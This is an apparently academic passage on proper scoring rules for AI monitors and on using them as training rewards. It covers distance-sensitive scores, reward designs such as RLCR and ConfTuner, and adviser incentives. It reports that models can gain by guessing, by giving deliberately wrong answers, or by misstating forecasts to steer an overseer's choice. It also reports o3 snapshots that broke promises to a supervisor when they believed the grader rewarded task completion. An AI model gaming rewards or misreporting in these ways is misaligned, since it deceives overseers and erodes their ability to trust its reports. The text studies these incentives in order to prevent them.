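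Before we can call a score sensitive to distance, we need to define when one report is further from the outcome than another. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) uses Staël von Holstein's 1970 definition. A report p′ is more distant from outcome i than a different report p if P′ₖ ≥ Pₖ for every level k below i, and P′ₖ ≤ Pₖ for level i and every level above it. This means we can turn p′ into p by moving probability towards i from one or both sides. By this definition, B's report is more distant than A's. The ranked score always gives the more distant report a higher loss, because none of that report's gaps is smaller and at least one is larger.

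The definition leaves many pairs of reports unranked by distance. For example, if the middle of three levels occurs, the definition does not rank a report that is certain of the top level against one that splits its probability evenly between the top and the bottom, because turning one into the other means moving probability past the true level. Much of the philosophical dispute later in this section is about pairs like this.

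Any strictly proper rule for yes/no questions can replace the square in each term, and the terms can have different weights. Suppose the overseer thinks the step from serious to catastrophic matters ten times as much as each lower step, and so multiplies the last term by 10. A's loss becomes 2.5 and B's becomes 3.0. B still does worse, but by a much smaller proportion, because "serious" is now almost as far from "catastrophic" as "harmless" is.

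### Kernel scores

Many sets of outcomes, such as types of incident or machines in a network, don't lie on a line as severity levels do. For these, an overseer can start from a table of distances d(i, j) that is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal and positive entries elsewhere. The average distance between the report and the outcome, p₁d(i, 1) + … + pₙd(i, n), is not a proper score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an action has a 60% chance of being harmless and a 40% chance of being catastrophic, and the distance between the two outcomes is 3. The honest report has an expected loss of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 3 = 1.44. Reporting that the action is certainly harmless has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the forecaster does better by hiding the 40% chance of catastrophe.

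A kernel score corrects this by subtracting half the average distance between two independent draws from the report:

S(p, i) = Σⱼ pⱼ d(i, j) − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ d(j, k).

The second term lowers the loss for forecasters who report uncertainty. In the example, it halves the honest forecaster's expected loss to 0.72 and leaves the false report's expected loss at 1.2.

Whether the correction is always large enough depends on the distances. If we write out the excess loss and collect terms, we get

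D(p, q) = −½ Σⱼ Σₖ (pⱼ − qⱼ)(pₖ − qₖ) d(j, k).

Because the differences pⱼ − qⱼ add up to zero, the score is proper if Σⱼ Σₖ xⱼ xₖ d(j, k) ≤ 0 for every list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ that adds up to zero, and strictly proper if the double sum is negative whenever the numbers are not all zero. This condition on the distances is called conditional negative definiteness. It is also necessary, because any list that adds up to zero is a multiple of the difference between two probability reports. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, credit the result to Gneiting and Raftery (2007).

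The quadratic and ranked scores are both special cases of the kernel score. If every pair of different outcomes is at distance 1, the kernel score is (1 − pᵢ) − ½(1 − |p|²), which is half the quadratic loss. So the quadratic rule treats all wrong answers as equally far from the truth. If d(i, j) is the number of levels between i and j, the kernel score equals the ranked score. For monitor B, the average distance to the outcome is 1.5 and the correction is 0.75, so the score is 0.75, as before.

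With other distances, the kernel score may not be strictly proper, or even proper. Galdran notes that graders of disease severity usually make penalties grow with the square of the distance. With squared distances between levels, the kernel score reduces to (m − i)², where m is the mean level of the report. This is proper but not strictly proper, because a report split evenly between harmless and catastrophic has the same mean as one split evenly between minor and serious. With cubed distances, the score isn't proper at all. On a three-level scale, a forecaster who thinks the two ends are equally likely and the middle is impossible has an expected loss of 2 for reporting that belief, but only 1 for reporting certainty in the middle. An overseer who wants the penalty for a three-level miss to be 27 times the penalty for a one-level miss can't get that from a proper kernel score.

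### Networks and hierarchies

Counting links, a natural way to measure distance in a network, can also break the condition. Suppose a fault lies in one of five machines: two servers and three workstations. Each server is linked to every workstation, and there are no other links. A server and a workstation are then one link apart, while two machines of the same kind are two links apart. A forecaster is certain that the fault is in a server and thinks the two servers are equally likely. Reporting this belief has an expected loss of 1/2, but spreading the report evenly over the three workstations has an expected loss of only 1/3.

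Hilfiker and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every link as a one-ohm resistor and defining the distance d(i, j) as the electrical resistance between i and j. Extra routes between two points lower the resistance, so points joined by more routes count as closer. In the example, the distance is 2/3 between the two servers, 2/3 between a server and a workstation, and 1 between two workstations. The honest report now has an expected loss of 1/6, and the false one still has 1/3. The kernel score with these distances is called the Resistance score, and Hilfiker and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper on every connected network.

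It reduces to the quadratic score, apart from a constant factor, when every outcome is linked to every other, and to the ranked score when the outcomes form a single chain. On large networks with many links per outcome, however, the resistance between two outcomes depends almost entirely on how many links each has. That part cancels out of the score, and nobody has shown whether the remainder still reflects the overall shape of the network. For such networks, the paper offers the Diffusion score, which is also strictly proper and has a setting that shifts the emphasis from finding the exact outcome to finding the right cluster.

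Hierarchies are the simplest case. A tree has only one route between any two points, so the resistance between them is the number of links. Suppose an overseer sorts incidents into types, with "malware" and "phishing" under "cyber", "toxin" under "biological", and both headings under a single root. Malware is two links from phishing and four from toxin. If the incident is malware, a report split evenly between malware and phishing has a loss of 0.5, while one split evenly between malware and toxin has a loss of 1. The quadratic rule gives both reports the same loss.

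Several popular metrics for hierarchies aren't proper. Hierarchical error distance, introduced with the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, measures how far up the tree one must go from the model's top guess to find a category that also contains the correct answer. A common variant averages this distance over the top five guesses. Neither accounts for how confident the model was.

Hilfiker and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by running ten pretrained image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They arranged the 1,000 possible labels in a tree taken from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The Resistance score ranked the models almost exactly as the plain error rate and the quadratic score did, with rank correlations of 0.99, and its correlation with the logarithmic ranking was 0.94. The five-guess distance had almost no correlation with the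 error rate (−0.07), and it placed ResNet-50, which had the third-lowest error rate, last of the ten. An overseer who only wants to know which of ten general classifiers is best therefore gains little from a score that accounts for distance and can be badly misled by an improper one.

Quadratic loss and the Resistance score can rank two models differently on the same image. For a photograph of a tabby cat, ResNet-50 gave the correct label a probability of 59% and Swin-Tiny gave it 31%, so ResNet-50 had a much lower quadratic loss, at 0.22 against 0.75. But Swin-Tiny gave about 83% to cats of some kind, while ResNet-50 gave only about 70%. The Resistance score reversed the order, with losses of 1.02 for Swin-Tiny and 1.37 for ResNet-50. If "cat" stood for "dangerous" and the breed for the exact kind of danger, many overseers would prefer the Resistance score's ranking.

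Strictly proper scores that use the same tree can still rank models differently. Hierarchical cross-entropy applies a logarithmic loss at each branch on the way to the true label and can give more weight to branches near the root. On a photograph of a hot dog, one model gave 76% to "bagel" and under 1% to "hotdog". Another gave 17% to "hotdog" and spread the rest widely, with "hook" as its top guess. Hierarchical cross-entropy gave the first model the lower loss because a bagel is close to a hot dog in the tree, while the Resistance score gave the second the lower loss. Even after settling the distances, an overseer has to decide how much credit to give a near miss compared with some probability on the exact answer.

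### Oddie's theorem

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie (2016) argues that propriety, the requirement that a score reward honest reports, conflicts with Proximity, a principle about closeness to the truth. Under Proximity, if a report divides its probability among several outcomes, moving all of it to the one closest to the truth cannot make the report less accurate. If there are eight planets, for example, being certain that there are seven must be at least as accurate as dividing one's belief among seven, three and twenty.

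Oddie considers measures that grade every proposition one can form from the outcomes, such as "it will be hot" or "it will be hot or rainy", and then combine the grades. The main assumptions are:

- Additivity: the total loss is a weighted sum of penalties, one for each proposition. Each penalty depends only on the probability the report gives the proposition and on whether it is true.
- Boundedness: the penalty runs from 0 for certainty in the right answer to 1 for certainty in the wrong one.
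- Symmetry: giving probability p to a true proposition costs as much as giving 1 − p to a false one. (This is not relabelling symmetry.)

The penalty must also fall as the probability moves towards the truth, and propositions with the same internal pattern of distances must have equal weights.

The proof uses tomorrow's weather, which is either hot or cold and either rainy or dry. The distance between two kinds of weather is the number of facts on which they differ. Let h be the penalty for reporting probability ½ for a proposition. Someone whose actual probability is ½ could instead report zero, at an expected penalty of ½, so propriety requires h to be at most ½. Oddie shows that h must be less than ½.

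Suppose the truth is hot and rainy. One forecaster is certain of hot and dry. Another splits probability evenly between hot and dry, and cold and rainy, each of which gets one fact wrong. The first forecaster is right about "hot" and completely wrong about "rainy", for a total penalty of 1. The second gives each proposition probability one half. If the penalty for that is h, the total is 2h, which is less than 1. The other propositions on which the two forecasts differ form similar pairs. Under Proximity, the second forecaster must not score better, so all these propositions must have zero weight, and so must all others with the same patterns of distances.

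The only informative propositions left are "it will be rainy exactly if it is hot" and its negation. Suppose a third forecaster splits her probability between hot and dry, and cold and dry. The first forecaster is wrong about both remaining propositions and has a loss of 1 on each, while the third has a loss of only h on each. But of the two outcomes the third considers possible, the first is certain of the one closer to the truth, so Proximity fails again. Oddie also considers weights that depend on which outcome is true. This argument does not rule them out, but a slightly stronger form of Proximity does. It requires the loss to fall when probability moves from one outcome to another that is closer to the truth and previously had no probability.

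The conflict takes less algebra to show with the ranked score. Suppose the middle of three levels occurs, so the correct running totals are 0 and 1. A report split evenly between the ends has running totals of 0.5 and 0.5, and its loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A report that is certain of the top level has running totals of 0 and 0, and its loss is 1. Both reports put all their probability one level from the truth, yet the split report scores better, which Proximity forbids.

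Dropping boundedness doesn't help. With almost any choice of weights, unlimited penalties make every false certainty infinitely bad, so the score can't rank false certainties by closeness, and Oddie shows that the remaining choice fails too. Oddie thought that dropping additivity might work, though the prospects looked "far from promising". Dropping additivity in fact makes the basic form of Proximity easy to satisfy. One such score is the ranked score on three levels with one change. Whenever a report gave zero probability to what happened, the loss becomes 2 plus the report's average distance from the outcome. This new loss is never smaller than the original, and honest forecasters never expect to incur it, so the score stays strictly proper. The split and the false certainty now both lose 3, as Proximity allows. But the loss now jumps abruptly. If the forecaster who split evenly between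 the ends had given the middle level one chance in a billion, the loss would be about 0.5 instead of 3. No overseer would want a grade to depend so heavily on such a small difference.

### Weaker conditions

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues that Proximity demands too much to be an axiom. It allows a report only two merits, the probability it gives to the truth and how close the rest of its probability lies to the truth. Someone can care about closeness and still think it matters how evenly the report divides its probability among false answers.

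Evenness has a practical justification. If a forecaster may face bets at any odds, all equally likely, the expected loss from giving probability x to a false proposition is x²/2. Two false propositions at 50% then produce a total expected loss of 0.25, while one at 100% produces 0.5. On the three-level scale, the split report is half wrong about "at least the middle level" and half wrong about "at most the middle level", while the report that is certain of the top is completely wrong about "at most the middle level". If the overseer takes separate precautions on each question, the split report will usually lead to less harmful mistakes.

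Schoenfield replaces Proximity with a condition that holds other features fixed. If two reports differ only in swapping the probabilities of two levels on the same side of the true one, the report that gives the closer level more probability must count as more accurate. The ranked score, which is the sum of quadratic penalties on propositions of the form "at most level k", satisfies this condition.

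The words "on the same side" matter. Suppose a scale runs harmless, minor, moderate, serious, catastrophic, and the outcome is moderate. Compare two reports:

| | Harmless | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Catastrophic | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0.79 |
| Second report | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.91 |

The second report moves 20 percentage points from catastrophic, two levels from the truth, to minor, one level away. Its ranked score still gets worse because 80% of its probability now lies below the truth and its errors no longer balance. Schoenfield proves that the ranked score rewards closeness if we hold fixed the probability of the true outcome and how even the report's probabilities are across the false "at most" and "at least" propositions.

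Galdran objects to the same feature. When the middle of three grades is correct, a report of 30%, 40%, 30% gets a better ranked score (0.18) than a report of 45%, 50%, 5% (0.205), although the second gives more probability to the truth. Galdran proposes adding up the absolute gaps between running totals and squaring the sum. This removes the preference for balance but also propriety. Under the normalized form in Galdran's worked example, a forecaster who believes 45%, 10%, 45% has an expected loss of 0.245 for reporting honestly and 0.225 for claiming certainty in the middle grade. Without the square, the sum of absolute gaps is the average distance from the outcome, which rewarded hiding a 40% chance of catastrophe. Schoenfield shows that this absolute score meets a much stronger closeness condition than the quadratic version. An overseer who finds the preference for balance odd should probably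 still accept it, because these ways of removing it reward dishonest reports.

Schoenfield's proofs cover ordered scales and outcomes made up of separate yes/no facts, like the weather, but not every possible table of distances. McCutcheon's *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* gives a strictly proper score that works for any table of distances between finitely many outcomes. The score is a weighted sum of logarithmic losses, one for each pair of outcomes. Each loss treats the two outcomes in its pair as a single outcome, and closer pairs get more weight, for instance 1/(1 + d) for a pair at distance d.

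The sum is strictly proper because each part is a proper score and a false report can't tie with an honest one on every part. It rewards near misses because probability on a wrong outcome j counts as correct only in the question that merges j with the truth, and that question has more weight when j is close. In the opening example, with weights of 1/(1 + d), monitor A's loss is 1.33 and monitor B's is 1.50. In the table above, McCutcheon's score gives the second report the lower loss, by 0.12. McCutcheon's theorem has no condition about sides. It allows probability to move to a closer outcome from any further one, provided the closer outcome doesn't end up with more than the further one had at first.

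The theorem applies only to reports that give the true outcome some probability. If a catastrophe occurs, a monitor that put all its probability on "serious" has the same infinite loss as one that put it all on "harmless", even though "serious" is closer to the truth. McCutcheon's note leaves open whether a bounded score could meet the same condition for every finite set of outcomes. The ranked score meets it on three evenly spaced levels, where its loss never exceeds 2, but not on five, as the table shows.

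### The case for ignoring distance

Some forecasters reject distance sensitivity altogether. In football, the ranked score became popular after Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that distance sensitivity does not help people choose between forecasting systems.

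The dispute centres on pairs of forecasts such as α, which gives 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and β, which gives 60%, 20% and 20%. If the home team wins, the ranked score is 0.195 for α and 0.200 for β, where lower is better. Constantinou and Fenton agree that α did better, since it gave more probability to a draw, the result closest to a home win. Wheatcroft answers that a single result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. If a home win was certain, β was closer to the truth about the only possible result, and α scored better because of the probability it gave to an impossible draw.

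Wheatcroft then tested how quickly each score identifies a perfect forecaster. The first simulation used five pairs of forecasts from the 2012 paper. One system always knew the true probabilities, and the other always gave the wrong forecast from the pair. The logarithmic score generally picked out the perfect system most often. The ranked score did worst on a pair whose forecasts differed only in how they divided 40% between a draw and an away win, and extra matches helped it less than they helped the other scores. The second simulation drew realistic probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. When the imperfect forecasts were very close to the true ones, the logarithmic score did best, followed by the quadratic score and then the ranked score. With larger errors, the logarithmic score still did best, and the other two were about equal.

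Theory predicts much of this, since the logarithmic score measures how strongly the results favour one system over another. If one of two systems is a perfect forecaster, and either is equally likely to be, choosing the one with the better logarithmic score gives the best chance of picking it. So the simulations show that the ranked score is less efficient at finding a perfect forecaster. But an overseer usually has to choose between imperfect monitors, and Wheatcroft leaves to future work the question of which imperfect forecasts to favour.

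Wheatcroft also suggests that a gambler who only cares whether the away team wins should turn the forecasts into yes/no forecasts of that event and score those separately. The same advice suits an overseer making a single decision, such as whether to shut a system down when the harm may exceed "serious". The ranked score is the sum of such yes/no scores over every cut-off, so it suits an overseer who acts at several cut-offs and wants one number. If the aim is only to find which monitor has the most accurate probabilities, the logarithmic score needs less data.

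### Checking a score and its distances

To test whether a score depends on distance, an overseer can keep the true outcome fixed, shuffle the probabilities that the report gave to the other outcomes, and compute the loss again. If no shuffle changes the loss for any report or outcome, the score treats all wrong answers alike. The outcome has to stay fixed because a logarithmic score with a different constant for each outcome can change when all the labels are permuted, even though it doesn't depend on distance. If the loss changes, the overseer should also check that it falls when probability moves to outcomes closer to the true one.

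A score that passes may still use the wrong distances, so the overseer should ask who set them. Often nobody chose the distances in the ranked score, where the step from harmless to minor counts as much as the step from serious to catastrophic only because each is one step on the list. Inserting an unused level, "moderate", between minor and serious raises monitor B's loss from 0.75 to 1.00 and leaves monitor A's at 0.25, although neither monitor gave the new level any probability. Someone who edits the list of levels can therefore change the comparison between monitors without any new evidence about them.

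The choice of questions can also determine how far apart the levels are for scoring. Suppose an overseer asks for the probability of every range of levels on the four-level scale, such as "minor or serious", instead of only the "at most" ranges, and adds up the quadratic losses. If the action is harmless, a monitor certain of "serious" and one certain of "catastrophic" each get six of the ten ranges wrong, so they tie even though "catastrophic" is further from the truth. Schoenfield explains that levels in the middle of a scale belong to more ranges than levels at the ends, which increases the loss for a wrong answer in the middle.

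Distances also depend on the purpose. In Schoenfield's example, a host who needs enough chairs for fifteen guests should count an answer of fourteen as closer than thirteen. If the guests will play a game in pairs, thirteen is closer because, like fifteen, it is odd. A hierarchy of topics might place an explanation of how vaccines work next to instructions for growing the virus. That suits a librarian, but not an overseer who has to decide which of the two to block.

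## Rewarding a model by its score

Forecasters cannot react to a score that ranks their finished forecasts. But when the score is used as a reward, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it. Under a strictly proper rule, misstating a probability does not raise the expected reward. The rule can still reward the wrong behaviour when a language model also chooses the answer that the probability refers to, or when an adviser's forecast changes what people do and therefore what happens.

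### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models don't require them to give probabilities. The grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. If a model assigns a date a 1 in 300 chance of being someone's birthday, its expected score is about 0.003 points for stating that date and 0 for admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

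Right/wrong grading treats an error and an abstention as equally bad, which few overseers would accept as an explicit axiom. Such grading is still common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric may still favour a fair answer containing made-up facts over an abstention.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. When p is 60%, for example, answering gains 0.2 points on average at a target of 50% and loses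 0.6 at a target of 75%.

Stating the target matters because a model needs the penalty to determine when not to answer. It also lets the overseer check whether the model follows the rule by asking the same questions at several targets. A model that follows the rule answers fewer questions as the target rises and gets a larger share of those answers right.

### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

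A model can also state its confidence and leave the choice of target to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

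The first term rewards correctness and the second is the quadratic penalty. Adding up rescaled points from the confidence-target test over all targets gives the same reward. If the points at target t are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which is y − t in either case. The model answers whenever c is above t, so adding up these points with a constant weight of 2 gives the integral of 2(y − t) from 0 to c. This is 2cy − c², which equals the RLCR reward because y² = y.

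For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest confidence, because the quadratic rule is strictly proper. If the answer has chance p of being right, an honest model expects a penalty of p(1 − p), so its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic rule fails this check. With that penalty in place of the quadratic one, an honest model expects p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p):

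| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, quadratic penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A model can always earn 0 by writing something certainly wrong and giving it zero confidence. Under the logarithmic penalty, this scores higher on average than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The rule is still strictly proper and the model's stated confidence is perfectly accurate, but training has made the answer worse.

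More weight on correctness helps, but no finite weight removes the problem. Let λ be the reward for a right answer and S(c, y) the penalty for confidence c. If the chance p rises slightly, the honest model's expected reward changes at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

(The stated confidence changes too, but this has no first-order effect because the honest confidence was already the best one.) The bracket is largest at p = 0, where it is the penalty for giving zero confidence to an answer that turns out right. The reward for correctness must be at least that large. This means λ must be at least 1 for the quadratic rule and at least 4/3 for the rule with threshold weights 1/√t, from the section on probability reports. The logarithmic penalty is infinite there, so no finite λ is large enough.

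So the feature that made the logarithmic rule attractive for monitors of rare disasters causes trouble in training, and how much depends on λ. With λ = 10, a deliberately wrong answer scores better on average than a real attempt only if the attempt has less than about a 0.012% chance of being right. This matters little unless the model works on problems it almost never solves. Limiting the stated confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9% also solves the problem, provided that λ is at least 6.9.

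Leaving out the correctness term is worse. Under the quadratic penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), so an answer that is certain to be wrong gets the same reward as one that is certain to be right. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, encourage models to give wrong answers on purpose.

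RLCR's p² reward gives a model less reason to improve on the questions it finds hardest, which an overseer may not want. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. Under right/wrong grading, both improvements add 0.1. With λ = 5, the two gains are 0.57 and 0.43, which are proportionally closer.

### What training achieved

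Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared RLCR with ordinary training on right/wrong rewards, then repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

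| | Accuracy, right/wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right/wrong reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Other datasets, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy barely changed on the tasks used for training, as the theory predicts. The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward, not the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained on right/wrong rewards, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the instruction from the RLCR model, the error rose to 0.09.

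A calibration error of 0.03 does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62% would have almost no calibration error, and its average quadratic penalty would be 0.235. The RLCR model's penalty was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on right/wrong rewards. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and much less came from telling right answers from wrong ones. Overseers who want to know which answers to check should look at that second ability.

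Deliberately wrong answers are a danger only when one reward covers both the answer and the confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, separate the two. The model writes its answer, a grader marks it, and training then adjusts only the confidence that follows. The model can state any whole percentage, and it gives percentage i some probability qᵢ. The loss is the average quadratic penalty,

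q₀(y − 0)² + q₁(y − 0.01)² + … + q₁₀₀(y − 1)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, stating i% has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (p − i/100)². The expected penalty is lowest when the model always states the percentage nearest to p. This calculation treats the answer as fixed, so it includes no reward for choosing a different one.

The results varied a lot between models, even though all three were trained with the same loss function. On HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. The theorem identifies the lowest point of the loss but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

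When the possible answers form a short list, the model can give a probability to each instead of picking one. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for deciding, among other things, which office should handle a court document. They use proper scoring rules as the training loss, and note that this has the same optimum as rewarding the model by its score but avoids the random variation of reinforcement learning. Even the logarithmic rule is safe here, because the model cannot make the question easier.

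### A score that appears only in the prompt

Some methods show a model its scores without training it. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a model play a game of 50 four-choice questions, stating its confidence in each answer and receiving a logarithmic score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. The method then adds the record of the game to the prompt for each new question and asks the model to think step by step. Average calibration error across four models and three benchmarks fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Step-by-step thinking alone reduced it to 0.17, and the game alone to 0.28.

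To see whether the scoring rule mattered, Fang and colleagues replaced it with a "symmetric linear" rule. With k possible answers, a right answer at confidence c earns c − 1/k and a wrong one loses the same amount. They describe this rule as strictly proper, but it isn't. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p(c − 1/k) − (1 − p)(c − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/k).

This is a straight line in c, so the best report is always at one end of the allowed range, which in the game runs from 25% to 99%. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.07 on average if it reports 60% and 0.148 if it reports 99%. If its chance of being right is 40%, its best report is 25%.

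The two rules led to almost the same results. Calibration error was 0.011 lower on average with the logarithmic rule, and Fang and colleagues conclude that users can pick whichever proper rule is easier to implement. But the linear rule is improper. A model that tried to maximise its linear score would have reported only 25% or 99%, and would have been less well calibrated. The small difference suggests that the models did not respond to the incentives of either rule.

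A simpler explanation for the improvement is the feedback in the record. Under both rules, the record lists the model's accuracy next to its average confidence and, where the gap is large, adds "You are currently overconfident." A model can follow that hint without working out which reports earn the best score. The experiment is therefore some evidence that feedback about overconfidence helps, but it doesn't give any evidence that the choice of rule is unimportant in training, where the score determines which behaviour gets stronger.

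This mistake is easy to catch before running anything. The first check is to assume a chance of being right, such as 60%, compute the expected reward for every confidence the model could state, and see whether the reward is highest at 60%. The second is to repeat this for other chances and see whether the maximum expected reward rises with the chance of being right. The linear rule fails the first check, and the logarithmic penalty with λ = 1 fails the second.

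### Whether trained models pursue the grade

These incentives matter most if training produces models that aim for a high grade. A model might instead learn habits that happened to earn rewards, without taking the grader into account. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

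The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. It also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations, though not equally in all of them.

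The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it more willing to break promises. It became much less willing once it believed that the grader cared about honesty.

A model like this has good reason to report its confidence honestly if the score is proper, and to exploit any loophole in the score. The study did not test confidence reports, but an overseer could adapt its method to them. One copy of a calibrated model would read that graders like confident answers, and another copy would read that they like cautious ones. If the two copies then state different levels of confidence, the model's calibration depends on what it thinks the grader wants, and it may not last once the model is in use and no grader applies the scoring rule.

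### Advice that the overseer acts on

Overseers often use forecasts to decide what to do, which lets a forecaster influence which of its forecasts is scored. Suppose a service has failed and two patches might repair it. Patch A works with probability 50% and patch B with probability 25%. The overseer asks a model for both probabilities, applies the patch with the higher one, and scores the forecast for that patch. The other forecast can't be scored because its patch is never tried.

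If the model is honest, the overseer applies A and the model's expected logarithmic loss is 0.693. If the model claims that A has only a 20% chance, the overseer applies B, and the model's honest forecast for B has an expected loss of 0.562, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with an even chance. Lying therefore lowers the model's expected loss and leaves the overseer with the worse patch. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes the numbers in this example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that no scoring rule with relabelling symmetry can prevent the problem when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the apparently best action. The quadratic rule has the same fault. On the severity scale, an honest forecaster has an expected quadratic loss of 0.75 for an action equally likely to lead to any of the four levels, and no loss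 for one that is certain to be catastrophic.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out which scores do keep an adviser honest. The adviser recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the overseer follows the recommendation. Apart from degenerate cases, the reward must have the form

(number of shares) × (utility obtained) − (price),

where utility is a number for how good the outcome is for the overseer, and the number of shares is never negative. The overseer in effect offers the adviser shares in the project at a rising price. Owning shares makes the adviser want the project to succeed. The adviser keeps buying until the next share costs more than it is worth, and so reveals the expected utility.

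For example, if utilities are positive, we can ask the adviser to report the expected utility m of its recommendation and give it a reward of mu − m²/2 when the outcome has utility u. If the true expected utility is μ, the best report is m = μ, which gives an average reward of μ²/2. Suppose a working patch has utility 1 and a failed one has utility 0. The average reward is then 0.125 for recommending A and 0.031 for recommending B, so the adviser recommends A.

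RLCR uses a rule of this kind. Its reward, 2cy − c², is exactly twice the example, with the answer as the action and correctness as the utility. The failure of the logarithmic penalty can also be described in these terms. With λ = 1, the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence is 1 + ln(c/(1 − c)), which is negative when c is below about 27%. A model with confidence below that level holds a negative number of shares in its own answer, so it gets more reward when the answer is wrong.

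The characterization also limits what an overseer can learn. The adviser has a strict incentive to report its recommendation and the expected utility, but not the probability of a disaster or the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose two plans had the same expected utility, but an honest adviser got a higher reward for one because its outcome was easier to predict. If we improve the other plan very slightly, the overseer should prefer it, but the adviser still gets a higher reward by recommending the first. The reward for honesty can therefore depend only on expected utility.

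It follows that some false forecasts earn the same average reward as honest ones. Let p be a false forecast that has the same expected utility as the truth q and gives some probability to everything that could happen under q. The average reward for reporting p is a linear function of the true distribution. It never exceeds the reward for honesty, and equals it when p is true. Expected utility is constant on the line segment from q through p to a point slightly beyond, so the reward for honesty is constant there too. The reward for reporting p reaches this upper limit at p, which is inside the segment, so by linearity it must equal the limit everywhere on the segment, including at q.

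Suppose one plan has utility 9 for certain and another has utility 10 with probability 90% and 0 with probability 10%. Both have an expected utility of 9, so an adviser who recommends the first can describe it as the second without lowering its expected score. A score of this kind therefore gives the adviser no incentive to provide accurate information about the bad outcome to someone who needs to prepare for it. One solution is to make one model's recommendation final and have a second model forecast the outcome. The overseer can score the second model with an ordinary strictly proper rule because its forecast cannot change the choice.

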